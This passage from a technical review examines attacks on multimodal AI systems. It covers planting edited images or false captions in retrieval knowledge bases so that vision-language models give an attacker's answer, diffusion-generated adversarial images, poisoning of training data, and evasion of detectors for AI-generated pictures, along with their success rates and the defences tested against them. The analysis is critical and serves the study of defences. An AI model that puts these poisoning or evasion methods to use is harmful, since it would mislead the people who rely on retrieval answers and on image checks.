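| Captions, Flickr30k | 67.0–88.0% | 47.1–65.4% |
| Shared embeddings, COCO | 66.8–84.1% | 45.6–61.2% |
| Shared embeddings, Flickr30k | 70.9–87.7% | 48.1–63.9% |

The retrieval rates would probably be lower in a realistic knowledge base. Liang and colleagues added the false pictures to ordinary photographs and don't mention including the genuine pictures that answered the questions. If those were missing, the edited picture of the pub only had to outrank unrelated scenes. Adding more unrelated photographs still lowered the retrieval rate, which with CLIP and COCO fell from 88.7% among 1,000 photographs to 66.8% among 30,000.

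The success rates also exclude questions for which the editing failed. Including them would lower the overall range from 40–65% to roughly 29–48%, assuming that none of the rejected pictures would have worked. The higher range is more relevant for an attacker who can retry the edit or choose among many questions, while the lower range is more relevant for one who has a single try at a single question.

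When the system retrieved the false picture, it gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. This rate differed little between the six answering models. It varied more with the kind of edit, at 86.9% for changes of colour and 53.9% for changes of layout.

The models could answer some of the questions correctly without any picture. With the false picture, they still gave the attacker's answer to 62.4% of these. The models were instructed to answer based on the retrieved image, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the picture outweighed their existing knowledge. A system that instructs its model to point out contradictions might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

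The same model, Gemma 4, proposed the false answers, planned the edits, checked the pictures and judged the results. This could have favoured the attack, but its judgements of the answers agreed closely with people's (κ = 0.89 on a sample of 120).

### Competing with the true entry

Two other attacks are a better test of retrieval because the true entry stays in the knowledge base. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system in which the retriever compares a user's typed question with stored images, then passes the best image and its caption to the answering model. The local attack targets one question. GPT-4 writes a false caption, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture to match. In a stronger version, an attacker with white-box access to the retriever makes small pixel changes that raise the picture's similarity to the question.

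Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, leave the picture unchanged. Their attack, MM-MEPA, alters only metadata such as captions and tags, so it suits sites where staff control the pictures but the public can edit the descriptions. It targets systems that score each entry by both its image and its text:

score = α cos(q, image) + (1 − α) cos(q, text)

Suppose α is 0.5, and the true entry's image has a similarity of 0.30 to the question and its caption a similarity of 0.60. The entry's score is 0.45. The same image with a false caption whose similarity is 0.80 scores 0.55 and ranks higher. To find such a caption, the attacker has a language model write several, discards those that match the image poorly, and keeps the one closest to the question.

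The table shows results on MultimodalQA, a set of questions about pictures and text. LLaVA answered each question using one retrieved entry. The two papers used different subsets of the questions.

| Attack and retriever | True entry retrieved before attack | True entry retrieved after attack | Planted entry retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG, no access (CLIP) | 83.2% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
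| MM-PoisonRAG, retriever access (CLIP) | 83.2% | 8.8% | 88.8% | 56.8% |
| MM-MEPA (CLIP) | 96.5% | 57.4% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| MM-MEPA (SigLIP) | 15.2% | 1.3% | 86.5% | 73.3% |

When an attacker had no access to the CLIP retriever, the true entry was retrieved more often than the attacker's false one. Vis-Poison's retrieval rates would probably fall too if the knowledge base contained the original pictures alongside the edited ones.

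A second ranking step can help the attacker. Some systems retrieve five entries and have a vision-language model choose the most relevant. When that model also read the captions, the success rate of the local attack without any access rose as high as 46.4%. A false caption that directly answers the question is likely to look relevant.

Retrieving a planted entry doesn't guarantee that the model will give the attacker's answer. On WebQA, where the system used two entries, access to the retriever raised the share of planted entries retrieved from 58.1% to 99.8%, but raised the rate of the attacker's answer only from 19.4% to 23.0%. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine entry beside the planted one helps the model recover. That can't explain much of the result, because the retriever found only 10.9% of the correct entries in the stronger attack.

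MM-MEPA's highest success rate, 91.6%, warrants even more caution. It comes from a system using SigLIP that was hardly working before the attack, when it found the true entry for only 15.2% of questions. Success is also defined loosely, as any answer that appears in the false caption, apparently even if the system never retrieved that caption. In one WebQA test, the reported success rate was 25.4%, although the system retrieved the planted entry for only 11.4% of questions.

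MM-PoisonRAG's global attack is meant to make the system answer every question wrongly. It starts with an image of random noise and changes it until its embedding is close to those of all the questions. Five entries with such images reduced retrieval of the true entry to 1.6% on MultimodalQA and 0% on WebQA. In one WebQA test, a single entry reduced accuracy to 0%, but the attacker needed white-box access to the retriever, the ranking model and the answering model. With the same access, the attack was least successful in a test on MultimodalQA, where the system still answered 23.2% of questions correctly. The global attack also transferred less well to other retrievers than the local one.

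### What each attacker can see and change

Poisoned-MRAG has the highest success rates of these attacks, but it requires the attacker to know the most about the user. The attacker must know in advance both the picture and the question that the user will submit. The simpler version plants copies of the user's picture, each with text that repeats the question and adds a false description. With five such entries per question among 481,782 entries, the eight answering models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average.

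People might notice that the picture and text don't match, so Liu and colleagues tested a second version. In it, DALL·E 3 draws a picture that fits the false text, and small pixel changes move that picture's embedding towards the embedding of the user's picture. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average with a pixel budget of 32/255, four times the classic 8/255. With the smaller budget, it still succeeded 74% of the time in one test.

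An attacker could plausibly know a standard product photograph in advance, but this is much less plausible for a picture that the user has just taken. The number of planted entries also helped the attack, because the system retrieved only three entries and the attacker could supply all of them. The second version became much less effective when the system retrieved more entries than the attacker had planted.

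*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents M³Att, an attack that doesn't require knowing users' questions in advance. It hides plausible medical errors in text and alters the accompanying images so that the system is more likely to retrieve them whatever a user asks. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of what kinds of entries the database contains.

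| Attack | What the attacker knows about questions | Access to models | What the attacker adds or changes | Where the false information is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vis-Poison | The target question | None | One image per question | Image |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local | The target question | None, or the retriever | One image and caption per question | Image and caption |
| MM-PoisonRAG, global | The whole set of questions | The retriever, or all models | Five entries in total, or one with full access | No particular false claim |
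| Poisoned-MRAG | The question and the user's picture | None, or the retriever | Five images with text per question | Text |
| MM-MEPA | The target question | None | Metadata only | Text |
| M³Att | No particular question | Not specified | Altered images with text | Text |

The attackers with no access still need models of their own. MM-MEPA's attacker, for example, has to measure how similar captions and pictures are, presumably with a public encoder such as CLIP.

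### Retrievers that favour generated images

Generating a picture may give an attacker an advantage even without optimising it. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found that several retrievers ranked AI-generated images above equally relevant photographs. For each photograph in Flickr30k and COCO, they combined its five captions into one description, generated several pictures from it with SDXL, and kept the picture most similar to the photograph. They searched the mixed collection with the original captions. The table shows how often the first result on Flickr30k was the right photograph or its generated counterpart.

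| Retriever | Photograph first | Generated picture first |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The bias was very large for FLAVA, moderate for four other retrievers and absent for BEIT-3, so an attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses can't rely on the bias.

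People who compared the pairs found the photograph more relevant in 46% of cases and the generated picture more relevant in only 14%, with the rest equal. Retrievers were also about as accurate on a collection of only photographs as on one of only generated pictures. These findings count against one possible explanation, that the generated pictures followed the captions more literally because the captions were used both to generate them and as the search queries.

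Xu and colleagues instead suggest that generated images leave an invisible signal in the embedding. They trained a corrected version of VSE and recorded how the correction changed the embeddings of generated images. When they applied the reverse change to real photographs, the photographs outranked the generated pictures. The bias also grew as they added more generated images to a retriever's training data. This could become a cycle, because highly ranked pictures are more likely to end up in the next training set.

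The correction penalises the retriever during training when it scores a generated picture above the matching photograph. Penalising half of these cases almost eliminated the bias towards generated pictures and slightly improved searches of real photographs. The retriever strongly preferred photographs when all of the cases were penalised, which would be a problem for a site with legitimate generated pictures.

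The closest later test, *Generative Ghost* (2025), found the same preference for AI-generated material across various video retrievers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) re-examined the similar claim about text and traced how the preference changed across stages of training. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) offers indirect support for still images. It found that CLIP's text embeddings tended to lie closer to generated images than to real ones, even when the text described something else, but it studied detection and did not test search rankings.

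Despite this bias, MM-PoisonRAG's fully generated pictures were retrieved less often than the true entries (36.0% versus 53.6%) when the attacker had no access to the retriever. Vis-Poison edits real photographs, and nobody has shown that the bias extends to a photograph with one altered detail.

### Why similarity checks fail

Cosine similarity is poorly suited to helping a provider reject pictures whose embeddings look unusual or don't match their captions, because it mainly measures whether two items concern the same subject. The edited picture of the pub, for example, still shows the pub. Liang and colleagues compared 180 false pictures and their captions with the originals. Similarity was above 0.8 for 98.9% of the pictures and 88.3% of the captions.

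The other attacks gave similar results. Edemacu and Shokri found that true and false captions were about equally similar to their pictures, so no threshold would separate them well. Ha and colleagues tested a check that flags pictures with too little similarity to their captions, and it caught none of their attacks. A second detector, which looked for odd text and signs of altered pixels, flagged 10.4% of the local attacks made without access and 3.2% to 4.0% of the global ones. It was set to flag 5% of genuine entries, so it caught a smaller share of the global attacks than flagging 5% of all entries at random would.

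Pictures that an attacker has optimised against the retriever may be easier to catch because they can be unusually similar to the question. On MultimodalQA, their similarity to the question was 31.2% higher than that of the true pictures. A provider could look for unusually high scores, but this would be little use against Vis-Poison, which doesn't optimise the embedding.

### Other defences

Liang and colleagues tested TruFor, a tool for detecting manipulated photographs, and it blocked only 3.9% of their pictures. Harmless retouching can leave the same traces as a false detail, which also makes detection harder for tools that look for synthetic images. A text check that looked for malicious instructions and verified each caption against the web blocked 22.8%. It blocked every entry from an older attack that relied on written instructions. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for genuine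 pictures.

Retrieving three pictures instead of one reduced the rate of false answers from 70.6% to 63.1%. The benefit would probably be larger with a knowledge base that contains the true picture, because the other two pictures in the experiment came from a general photo collection and were unlikely to contradict the false one.

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of defences against Poisoned-MRAG. The table gives success rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the answering model.

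| Defence | Copied picture | Altered picture | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Reword the question | 95% | 74% | – |
| Remove duplicate pictures | 54% | 94% | – |
| Search by picture only | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Search by text only | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| Search by each separately and combine | 85% | 65% | 60% |

The last three rows cover only 20 questions. Changing the search method weakened both attacks, but it damaged the system so badly that few providers would accept the change. Removing duplicates requires few resources and worked fairly well against copied pictures, because all five planted entries for a question used the same picture. An attacker could probably avoid this defence by making each copy slightly different, since it removes only exact duplicates.

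Rewording the question also did little to stop MM-MEPA. With CLIP and the answering model BLIP-2, the attack's success rate on MultimodalQA fell only from 50.0% to 48.5%. The reworded question still has nearly the same meaning, so its embedding stays close to that of the false caption.

Cleaning every stored picture with a diffusion model removes many adversarial pixel changes. In another test by Liu and colleagues, cleaning reduced the altered-picture attack's success rate by 66 percentage points, but the copied-picture attack's by only four points. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Cleaning 335,135 pictures took about 23 hours on four data-centre GPUs. It probably wouldn't restore the pub's red drainpipes, because the black ones are part of the visible scene.

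To catch a plausible false picture, a system needs evidence from outside the picture, such as who published it and whether independent pictures agree. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) proposes a defence that takes account of sources. Its benchmark tests whether a system can reject relevant but unreliable entries. It makes 16 versions of each question by pairing true or false text with a genuine image or one of seven kinds of corrupted image. Checking whether pictures agree has limits, since the knowledge base may hold only one picture of an obscure pub, and an attacker with several accounts could publish the same false detail more than once.

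## Images synthesised from scratch to fool classifiers

Someone attacking a classifier wants a picture that people recognise correctly but the classifier gets wrong. A false picture in a knowledge base works differently, because the answering model has to interpret it correctly, as it does when it identifies the drainpipes in the edited photograph of the pub as black. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) showed in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that a generator can make pictures that fool classifiers without starting from a photograph.

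The attacker controls the whole picture. In most experiments they also have white-box access to the classifier, or to another one that they hope makes similar mistakes. Song and colleagues give the example of a newly made stop sign, with an unusual size or lettering, that drivers recognise but a car's classifier does not. The attack harms whoever depends on the classifier's answer, such as the car's passengers or the users of a platform whose filter lets a forbidden picture through.

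### A definition with no original

Let o(x) be the label that people give a picture x, and f(x) the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any picture that looks realistic to people and satisfies

o(x) ≠ f(x)

The pixel-bound attack is a special case in which x must also lie within a distance ε of a correctly classified original. Dropping that condition gives the attacker far more pictures to choose from but makes the result harder to check. A robin is still a robin after a tiny change in brightness, so researchers can copy the label from the original, but a picture synthesised from scratch has no original to copy a label from.

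Taken literally, the definition also includes ordinary photographs that a classifier happens to misclassify. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, call these natural adversarial examples and synthesise more of them to find a classifier's weaknesses, though an attacker could use the same images.

### Searching the generator's input

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator g(z, y) turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of class y, and the other network is trained to tell those pictures from real ones. An auxiliary classifier c, trained alongside the generator, checks whether the picture belongs to class y.

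Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target classifier f labels 8. They keep y at 3 and search for a z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3))

and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

L₀ rewards the wrong answer. If the target's confidence in "8" rises from 0.01 to 0.9, this term falls from 4.6 to 0.1.

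L₁ keeps z close to its random starting point z⁰. It is zero while each of the m numbers in z stays within ε of its starting value, and grows once any of them moves further. Because ε limits only the generator's input, the pixels can still change a great deal. The term is meant to keep the images varied, because without it every search for a 3 might end at the same picture.

L₂ keeps the picture in the intended class, as judged by the auxiliary classifier c. This helps only if c and the target classifier f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not establish. If c made the same mistakes as f, L₂ would penalise the pictures the attacker wants.

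A small change in z can be enough to fool the classifier, for the same reason that small pixel changes can. If the classifier's score depends roughly linearly on z, the effects of slightly changing each of its m numbers in the right direction add up. In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues also added a limited amount of optimised noise to the generated image.

### Success against defended classifiers

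The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces sorted into male and female (CelebA). Song and colleagues chose these partly because people can label them easily. Five crowd workers labelled each picture or said that it belonged to no class, and the majority answer was used. The majority answer was correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits.

Two of the MNIST classifiers had certified defences, which come with a proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the answer for a stated share of images. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, could succeed no more than 35.0% of the time against one classifier and 5.8% against the other. Attacks using the generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time.

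Song and colleagues calculated these rates only from pictures that had already fooled the classifier. They collected 1,000 such pictures per digit and counted those that people gave the intended label. The rates therefore measure how often the generator drew the right digit, and don't show how many searches failed. For the digit 1, people gave the intended label to only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures.

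The next table covers classifiers trained on attacked images, including Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong class.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Pixel-bound attack succeeds | Generated picture succeeds | Generated picture with noise succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

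The pixel-bound attacks had an easier goal, since any wrong class counted as a success, but a much tighter limit on what they could change. Their success rates show that the MNIST and CelebA classifiers resisted most small changes, while the SVHN classifier did not. These rates are weak evidence about which attack is better.

Song and colleagues found moderate transfer when they tested the valid digits that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on five other classifiers, which mislabelled 4.9% to 22.9% of them. With the added noise, the range rose to 15.1% to 37.0%. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, so some of the increase may come from an ordinary pixel attack on top of the synthesis.

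People could often tell that the digits were synthetic. When shown a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the fake 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. They spotted pixel attacks strong enough to reach similar success rates more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

### How diffusion changed the method

GANs generate simple digits well, but with varied photographs, an attacker's search can move the latent vector z towards values the generator was not trained on, which distorts the images. A diffusion model generates an image over many steps, so the attacker can make many small changes instead of one large one.

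Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a push after each denoising step:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² s ∇ log f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

At each step, AdvDiff's generator produces the next state xₜ₋₁ for the intended class. The gradient ∇ gives the change that would most increase the target classifier's confidence in the wrong class yₐ. The attacker sets s, the strength of the push towards yₐ, and σₜ is the amount of random noise at that step. The push does little in the early steps because the classifier cannot recognise a picture that is still mostly noise. When the picture is finished, AdvDiff uses the classifier's output to adjust the starting noise, then runs the whole process again.

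*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScoreAG, which handles those early steps differently. At each step, ScoreAG estimates what the finished picture will look like and gives that estimate to the classifier. It then adds the classifier's gradient to the "score", the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable according to the generator. On CIFAR-10, adding the gradient at a strength of 0.125 already reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially with little loss of image quality. At 1.0, the classifier did worse than random guessing, but the pictures had visibly deteriorated.

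SD-NAE leaves the noise and the denoising alone and changes the prompt's representation. For a picture of a cat, it adjusts the embedding of the word "cat" to minimise

L(F(G(z; ê)), y) + λ R(ê, e)

G is Stable Diffusion, F is the target classifier and y is the wrong class. L is low when F gives the wrong answer, and R measures how far the new embedding ê has moved from the original e. Lin and colleagues ran 200 searches across ten ImageNet classes, and 43.5% fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Searching over the starting noise instead worked only 10% of the time, and searching over the embedding of the whole prompt worked 20% of the time. *SD-MIAE*, a method from *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), also optimises the embedding of the class word. Attackers can't type such an embedding into a hosted service,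 so they have to run the generator themselves.

*Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HAM, an attack that alters an existing photograph rather than synthesising an image from scratch. HAM doesn't limit how much pixels can change. It runs the diffusion process backwards for 12 steps to get a partly noisy version of the photograph, then removes the noise while pushing towards an error at every step. After each push, it resets the average and spread of the intermediate state's values to those of the unaltered photograph, so that small distortions don't accumulate.

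| Attack | What it changes | Starting point | Target | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | Every denoising step and the starting noise | Random noise | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.8% |
| ScoreAG, full strength | Every denoising step | Random noise | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Over 90% |
| SD-NAE | Embedding of the class word | Random noise | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes | 43.5% |
| HAM | The last 12 denoising steps | A photograph | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95.2% |

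None of these percentages depends on what people see in the pictures, and papers on other diffusion attacks use similar criteria. *AdjointDPM* (2023) reports that ResNet-50 misclassified 51.2% of 830 generated pictures, and *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates near 100% against the most robust classifiers on a public leaderboard. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds a push at each denoising step. *NatADiff* (2025) notes that it and comparable attacks need a classifier's gradients, so an attacker without access to the target has to rely on transfer.

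HAM was designed for transfer, that is, to fool classifiers other than the one its pictures were made against. Pictures made against ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 63.9% for ACA and 60.4% for DiffAttack, two earlier diffusion attacks. The same nine classifiers misclassified 11.9% of the unaltered photographs. When the pictures were made against Inception-v3 instead, HAM averaged 56.1%, below ACA's 62.3%.

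AdvDiff transferred less well when it aimed for a particular wrong class, fooling three other classifiers 14.9% to 20.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% to 52.0% for an untargeted version. A fourth classifier, BEiT, misclassified about 80% of the pictures from both versions and from two other diffusion attacks. Dai and colleagues do not report BEiT's error rate on pictures generated without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of that 80% the attacks caused.

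### Who decides what the picture shows

Kollovieh and colleagues asked 60 people to label 200 CIFAR-10 pictures, 50 of each kind, and took the most common answer.

| Pictures | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 98% | 100% |
| Real, altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated by ScoreAG to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

For the last row, the researchers kept only pictures that fooled the classifier, so the success rate would be 100% by the classifier's answers alone. It is 70% by Song and colleagues' definition, though with only 50 pictures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Altering a real photograph preserved the label far better than starting from noise, which counts in favour of methods like HAM.

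Part of the difference comes from selecting pictures by the classifier's errors. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of cats and 60 of them don't look like cats, matching the 6% of ordinary generated pictures that people labelled differently from the generator. A classifier that errs on 2% of recognisable pictures will mislabel about 19 of the other 940. If it also labels the 60 bad ones as something other than cats, about 79 pictures will count as classifier errors, although the generator made the mistake in about three quarters of them.

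An attack raises the number of real classifier errors, but it can also make the generator worse. The simplest way for a generator to make a classifier answer "dog" is to draw a dog, even when it was supposed to draw something else. Dai and colleagues call such pictures flipped-label examples and found that GANs often produce them. They argue that AdvDiff rarely does, citing precision, the share of generated pictures that fall among real ones. Precision dropped from 0.94 to 0.90 under AdvDiff and from 0.95 to 0.81 under the GAN attack. However, precision compares whole collections, so it cannot count the pictures that show the wrong thing. Dai and colleagues also observe that AdvDiff tends to mix in features of the wrong class, which could leave some pictures ambiguous.

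SD-NAE has a similar weakness. The term R is meant to keep the generated image a cat, but Lin and colleagues say that its weight λ can often be zero when the search is short, because the embedding doesn't move far. They counted a search as a success if the classifier erred at any step. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) runs a very similar search, over the embedding of one extra token in the prompt, to find failures of the generator. When the generator and the classifier disagree, either could be wrong, and somebody has to look at the image to find out.

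Song and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the classifier is more likely to be at fault, but the argument relies on strong assumptions. Their results for the digit 1 fit it poorly, since people rejected about half of those pictures.

Human labels don't settle every case. If 60% of people would call a digit a 4 and 40% would call it a 9, a majority of five workers will call it a 4 about 68% of the time. A classifier that answers "9" will then be counted as wrong, although 40% of people would agree with it. Only a specialist could tell many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, which is one reason Kollovieh and colleagues used CIFAR-10. The generated faces don't belong to real people, so they have no true gender for the workers or the classifier to identify.

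*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems with a narrower definition. The original must have exactly one correct label, people must still give the altered picture that label most often, and they must judge it to be about as unmodified as a real picture. This excludes ambiguous originals and all pictures made from scratch.

Fazlija and colleagues then tested the last condition by asking 346 participants to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All six attacks failed. AdvPP, a diffusion attack, was the most convincing, but it averaged −0.52, compared with +0.59 for the real photographs beside it, and fooled the classifier only 8.1% of the time. NCF, which recolours photographs, fooled the classifier 92.2% of the time but averaged −1.69. DiffAttack and ACA averaged −1.39 and −1.16.

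Automatic quality measures ranked NCF first, almost the reverse of how people judged it. This weakens the evidence for HAM's image quality, which rests on two such measures. But the classifier in the experiment had been trained on attacked images, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than usual.

An image can look modified and still show the right object, such as a stop sign in odd colours. An attacker may not care whether the image looks authentic if nobody will inspect it.

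### Generators trained on attacked pictures

A generator can produce adversarial examples without any search if its training pictures contain them. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) ran a pixel attack on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and succeeded with 51,918. They trained a diffusion model on the altered digits with their original labels, then used it to generate 100 new pictures of each digit. The classifier gave 93.6% of these pictures a label other than the one requested, compared with 0.5% for a generator trained on clean digits.

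Beerens and colleagues also trained generators on mixtures in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the pictures were attacked. The classifier's accuracy on the output fell roughly in proportion to the share of attacked pictures in the training data. A diffusion model learns to imitate what it is trained on, including the attack's faint patterns. The classifier made much the same mistakes on the generated digits as on the attacked ones, although the generator never received the classifier's labels.

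The attacker in this case contributes pictures to someone else's training set. The victims are the generator's developer and anyone who uses its output, for example to train a classifier. To affect many outputs, the attacker has to supply a large share of the training set, because the two shares are proportional. If this holds below 20%, the smallest share tested, supplying one picture in a thousand will affect only about one output in a thousand. The result is limited to one set of digits and to the classifier that the original attack targeted. Beerens and colleagues show examples of the new digits but report no human labelling, so some of the 93.6% may be poorly drawn.

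Generated pictures can poison a classifier's training as well. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the trained model to mislabel one chosen picture. The usual method adds small pixel changes to ordinary training pictures so as to minimise

1 − cos(∇L_poison, ∇L_target)

The first gradient is the change that training on the poisoned picture would make to the model's weights, and the second is the change that would produce the error the attacker wants. When the two point in the same direction, ordinary training on the poisoned pictures gradually teaches the model that error.

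Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, started from generated pictures instead of real ones. They weakly guided a diffusion model with the poisoning objective, applied the usual pixel changes to its output and kept the most effective results. The table compares their success rates with those of Witches' Brew, an earlier method that starts from real pictures. Both methods could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

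| Poisoned pictures | Witches' Brew | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 (0.05% of the training set) | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 (0.1%) | 20% | 70% |
| ImageNet, 50 (about 0.004%) | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 100 (about 0.008%) | 20% | 80% |

All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests few trials, but the advantage is consistent. In these tests, the attacker knew the design of the victim's model. When the victim used a different design, 50 poisoned pictures succeeded 37.5% of the time on a larger network from the same family, and even 100 succeeded only 13.75% of the time on an unrelated network. Three defences reduced the 70% rate to between 40% and 50%. The attacker also needs most of the victim's training set to train the diffusion model.

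People gave 96.8% of the generated pictures the intended label, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 photographs, so label validity was a much smaller problem here. The poisoning objective can push a picture towards the wrong class, but Souri and colleagues kept its influence weak to prevent this. They had people label the pictures before adding the final pixel changes, which could make some pictures look less natural.

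### Why proofs about small changes don't apply

A certified defence guarantees that, for a particular image x with label y,

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The guarantee covers a small region around x. A newly generated 3 usually lies outside the regions around all the known 3s, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Song and colleagues point out that their attack therefore doesn't break the certified defences. The proofs remain true, but they apply to attackers who make small changes to a known image. Computing a new certificate around the generated picture would guarantee only that the classifier gives nearby pictures the same wrong answer.

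Training on attacked images has a similar limit, because those images also stay close to known pictures. Dai and colleagues tested this and several other defences. In the table, AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that make bounded changes to an image's pixels, and the percentages are the share of pictures that still fooled the classifier.

| Defence | AutoAttack | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted |
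|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Training on attacked images | 56.2% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 38.9% | 47.6% | 82.8% |
| DiffPure | 22.2% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| Fewer colour levels | 19.8% | 15.8% | 52.6% |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. DiffPure purifies the picture by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. Both defences worked much better against AutoAttack than against the untargeted version of AdvDiff, probably in part because DiffPure moves pictures towards what a diffusion model would produce, and AdvDiff's pictures already come from a diffusion model.

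Kollovieh and colleagues had much better results with purification. On real CIFAR-10 photographs altered by ScoreAG, classifiers trained on attacked images were 38% to 48% accurate. Accuracy was 88.6% with DiffPure and 90.7% with ScoreAG's own purifier. But these were altered photographs, so the purifier could restore their original content, and the attack did not account for the purifier. Kollovieh and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that purification is less effective when the attack accounts for it.

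HAM also starts from photographs, yet 83.9% of its pictures succeeded against DiffPure on ImageNet. Purification can itself cause errors, and Wang and colleagues do not give the error rate for unaltered photographs after purification. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was only 89.0% accurate on unattacked images after DiffPure. HAM's average success rate across eight defences was 67.1%, compared with 60.7% for DiffAttack. The paper reports this as a 10.5% improvement, which is a relative figure. The gain is about six percentage points over DiffAttack and about five over ACA.

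Beerens et al. and Kollovieh et al. both suggest training classifiers on generated adversarial examples. The labels would need to be reliable, because a classifier trained on pictures with flipped labels would learn to label a dog as a cat. A system could also refuse every picture that appears to be AI-generated, but it would then depend on a second classifier, which an attacker could also try to fool.

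## Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

A platform that wants to label or refuse synthetic pictures needs a classifier that separates them from real ones. The classifier has to sort pictures by how they were made, not by what they show, so most detectors look for faint traces that generators leave in the pixels. People often can't tell whether a detector is wrong about a good synthetic picture, whereas anyone can see the mistake when a classifier calls a cat a dog.

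### Who gains from each error

Someone who spreads a fake picture wants detectors to classify it as real. In 2023, a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on social media and affected the stock market, although people quickly exposed it as fake. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) used this picture to test Sightengine, a commercial detector. Sightengine rated the original fake with 70% confidence, but after small pixel changes it rated the picture real with 91% confidence. Such evasion harms people who believe the picture and any real person it shows.

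An attacker may instead want a detector to label a real photograph as generated, for example to deny what an embarrassing photograph shows. The false label harms the photographer and anyone who needs the photograph as evidence. This kind of error may also be easy to cause. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) describes "image laundering", in which someone passes a real photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the component that compresses and rebuilds images. The copy looks almost the same as the original but has the traces of a generated image, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

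Moving the detector's threshold cannot solve both problems, since a threshold that catches more fakes also accuses more real photographs.

### RAID's seven detectors

RAID is a collection of altered pictures for testing detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 real photographs and used each one's caption to generate four counterparts, one each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. They altered all 24,000 pictures with three pixel-bound attacks, each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 altered pictures.

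The researchers built the attacks on seven detectors. They retrained four of these because the published versions did poorly on unaltered pictures, or at least below their potential. Two had done slightly worse than guessing.

Most results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that every real picture scores higher than every generated one. In each row of the table, the attacker had no access to the listed detector and used the other six to compute the pixel changes.

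| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 8/255 | AUROC, 16/255 | AUROC, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
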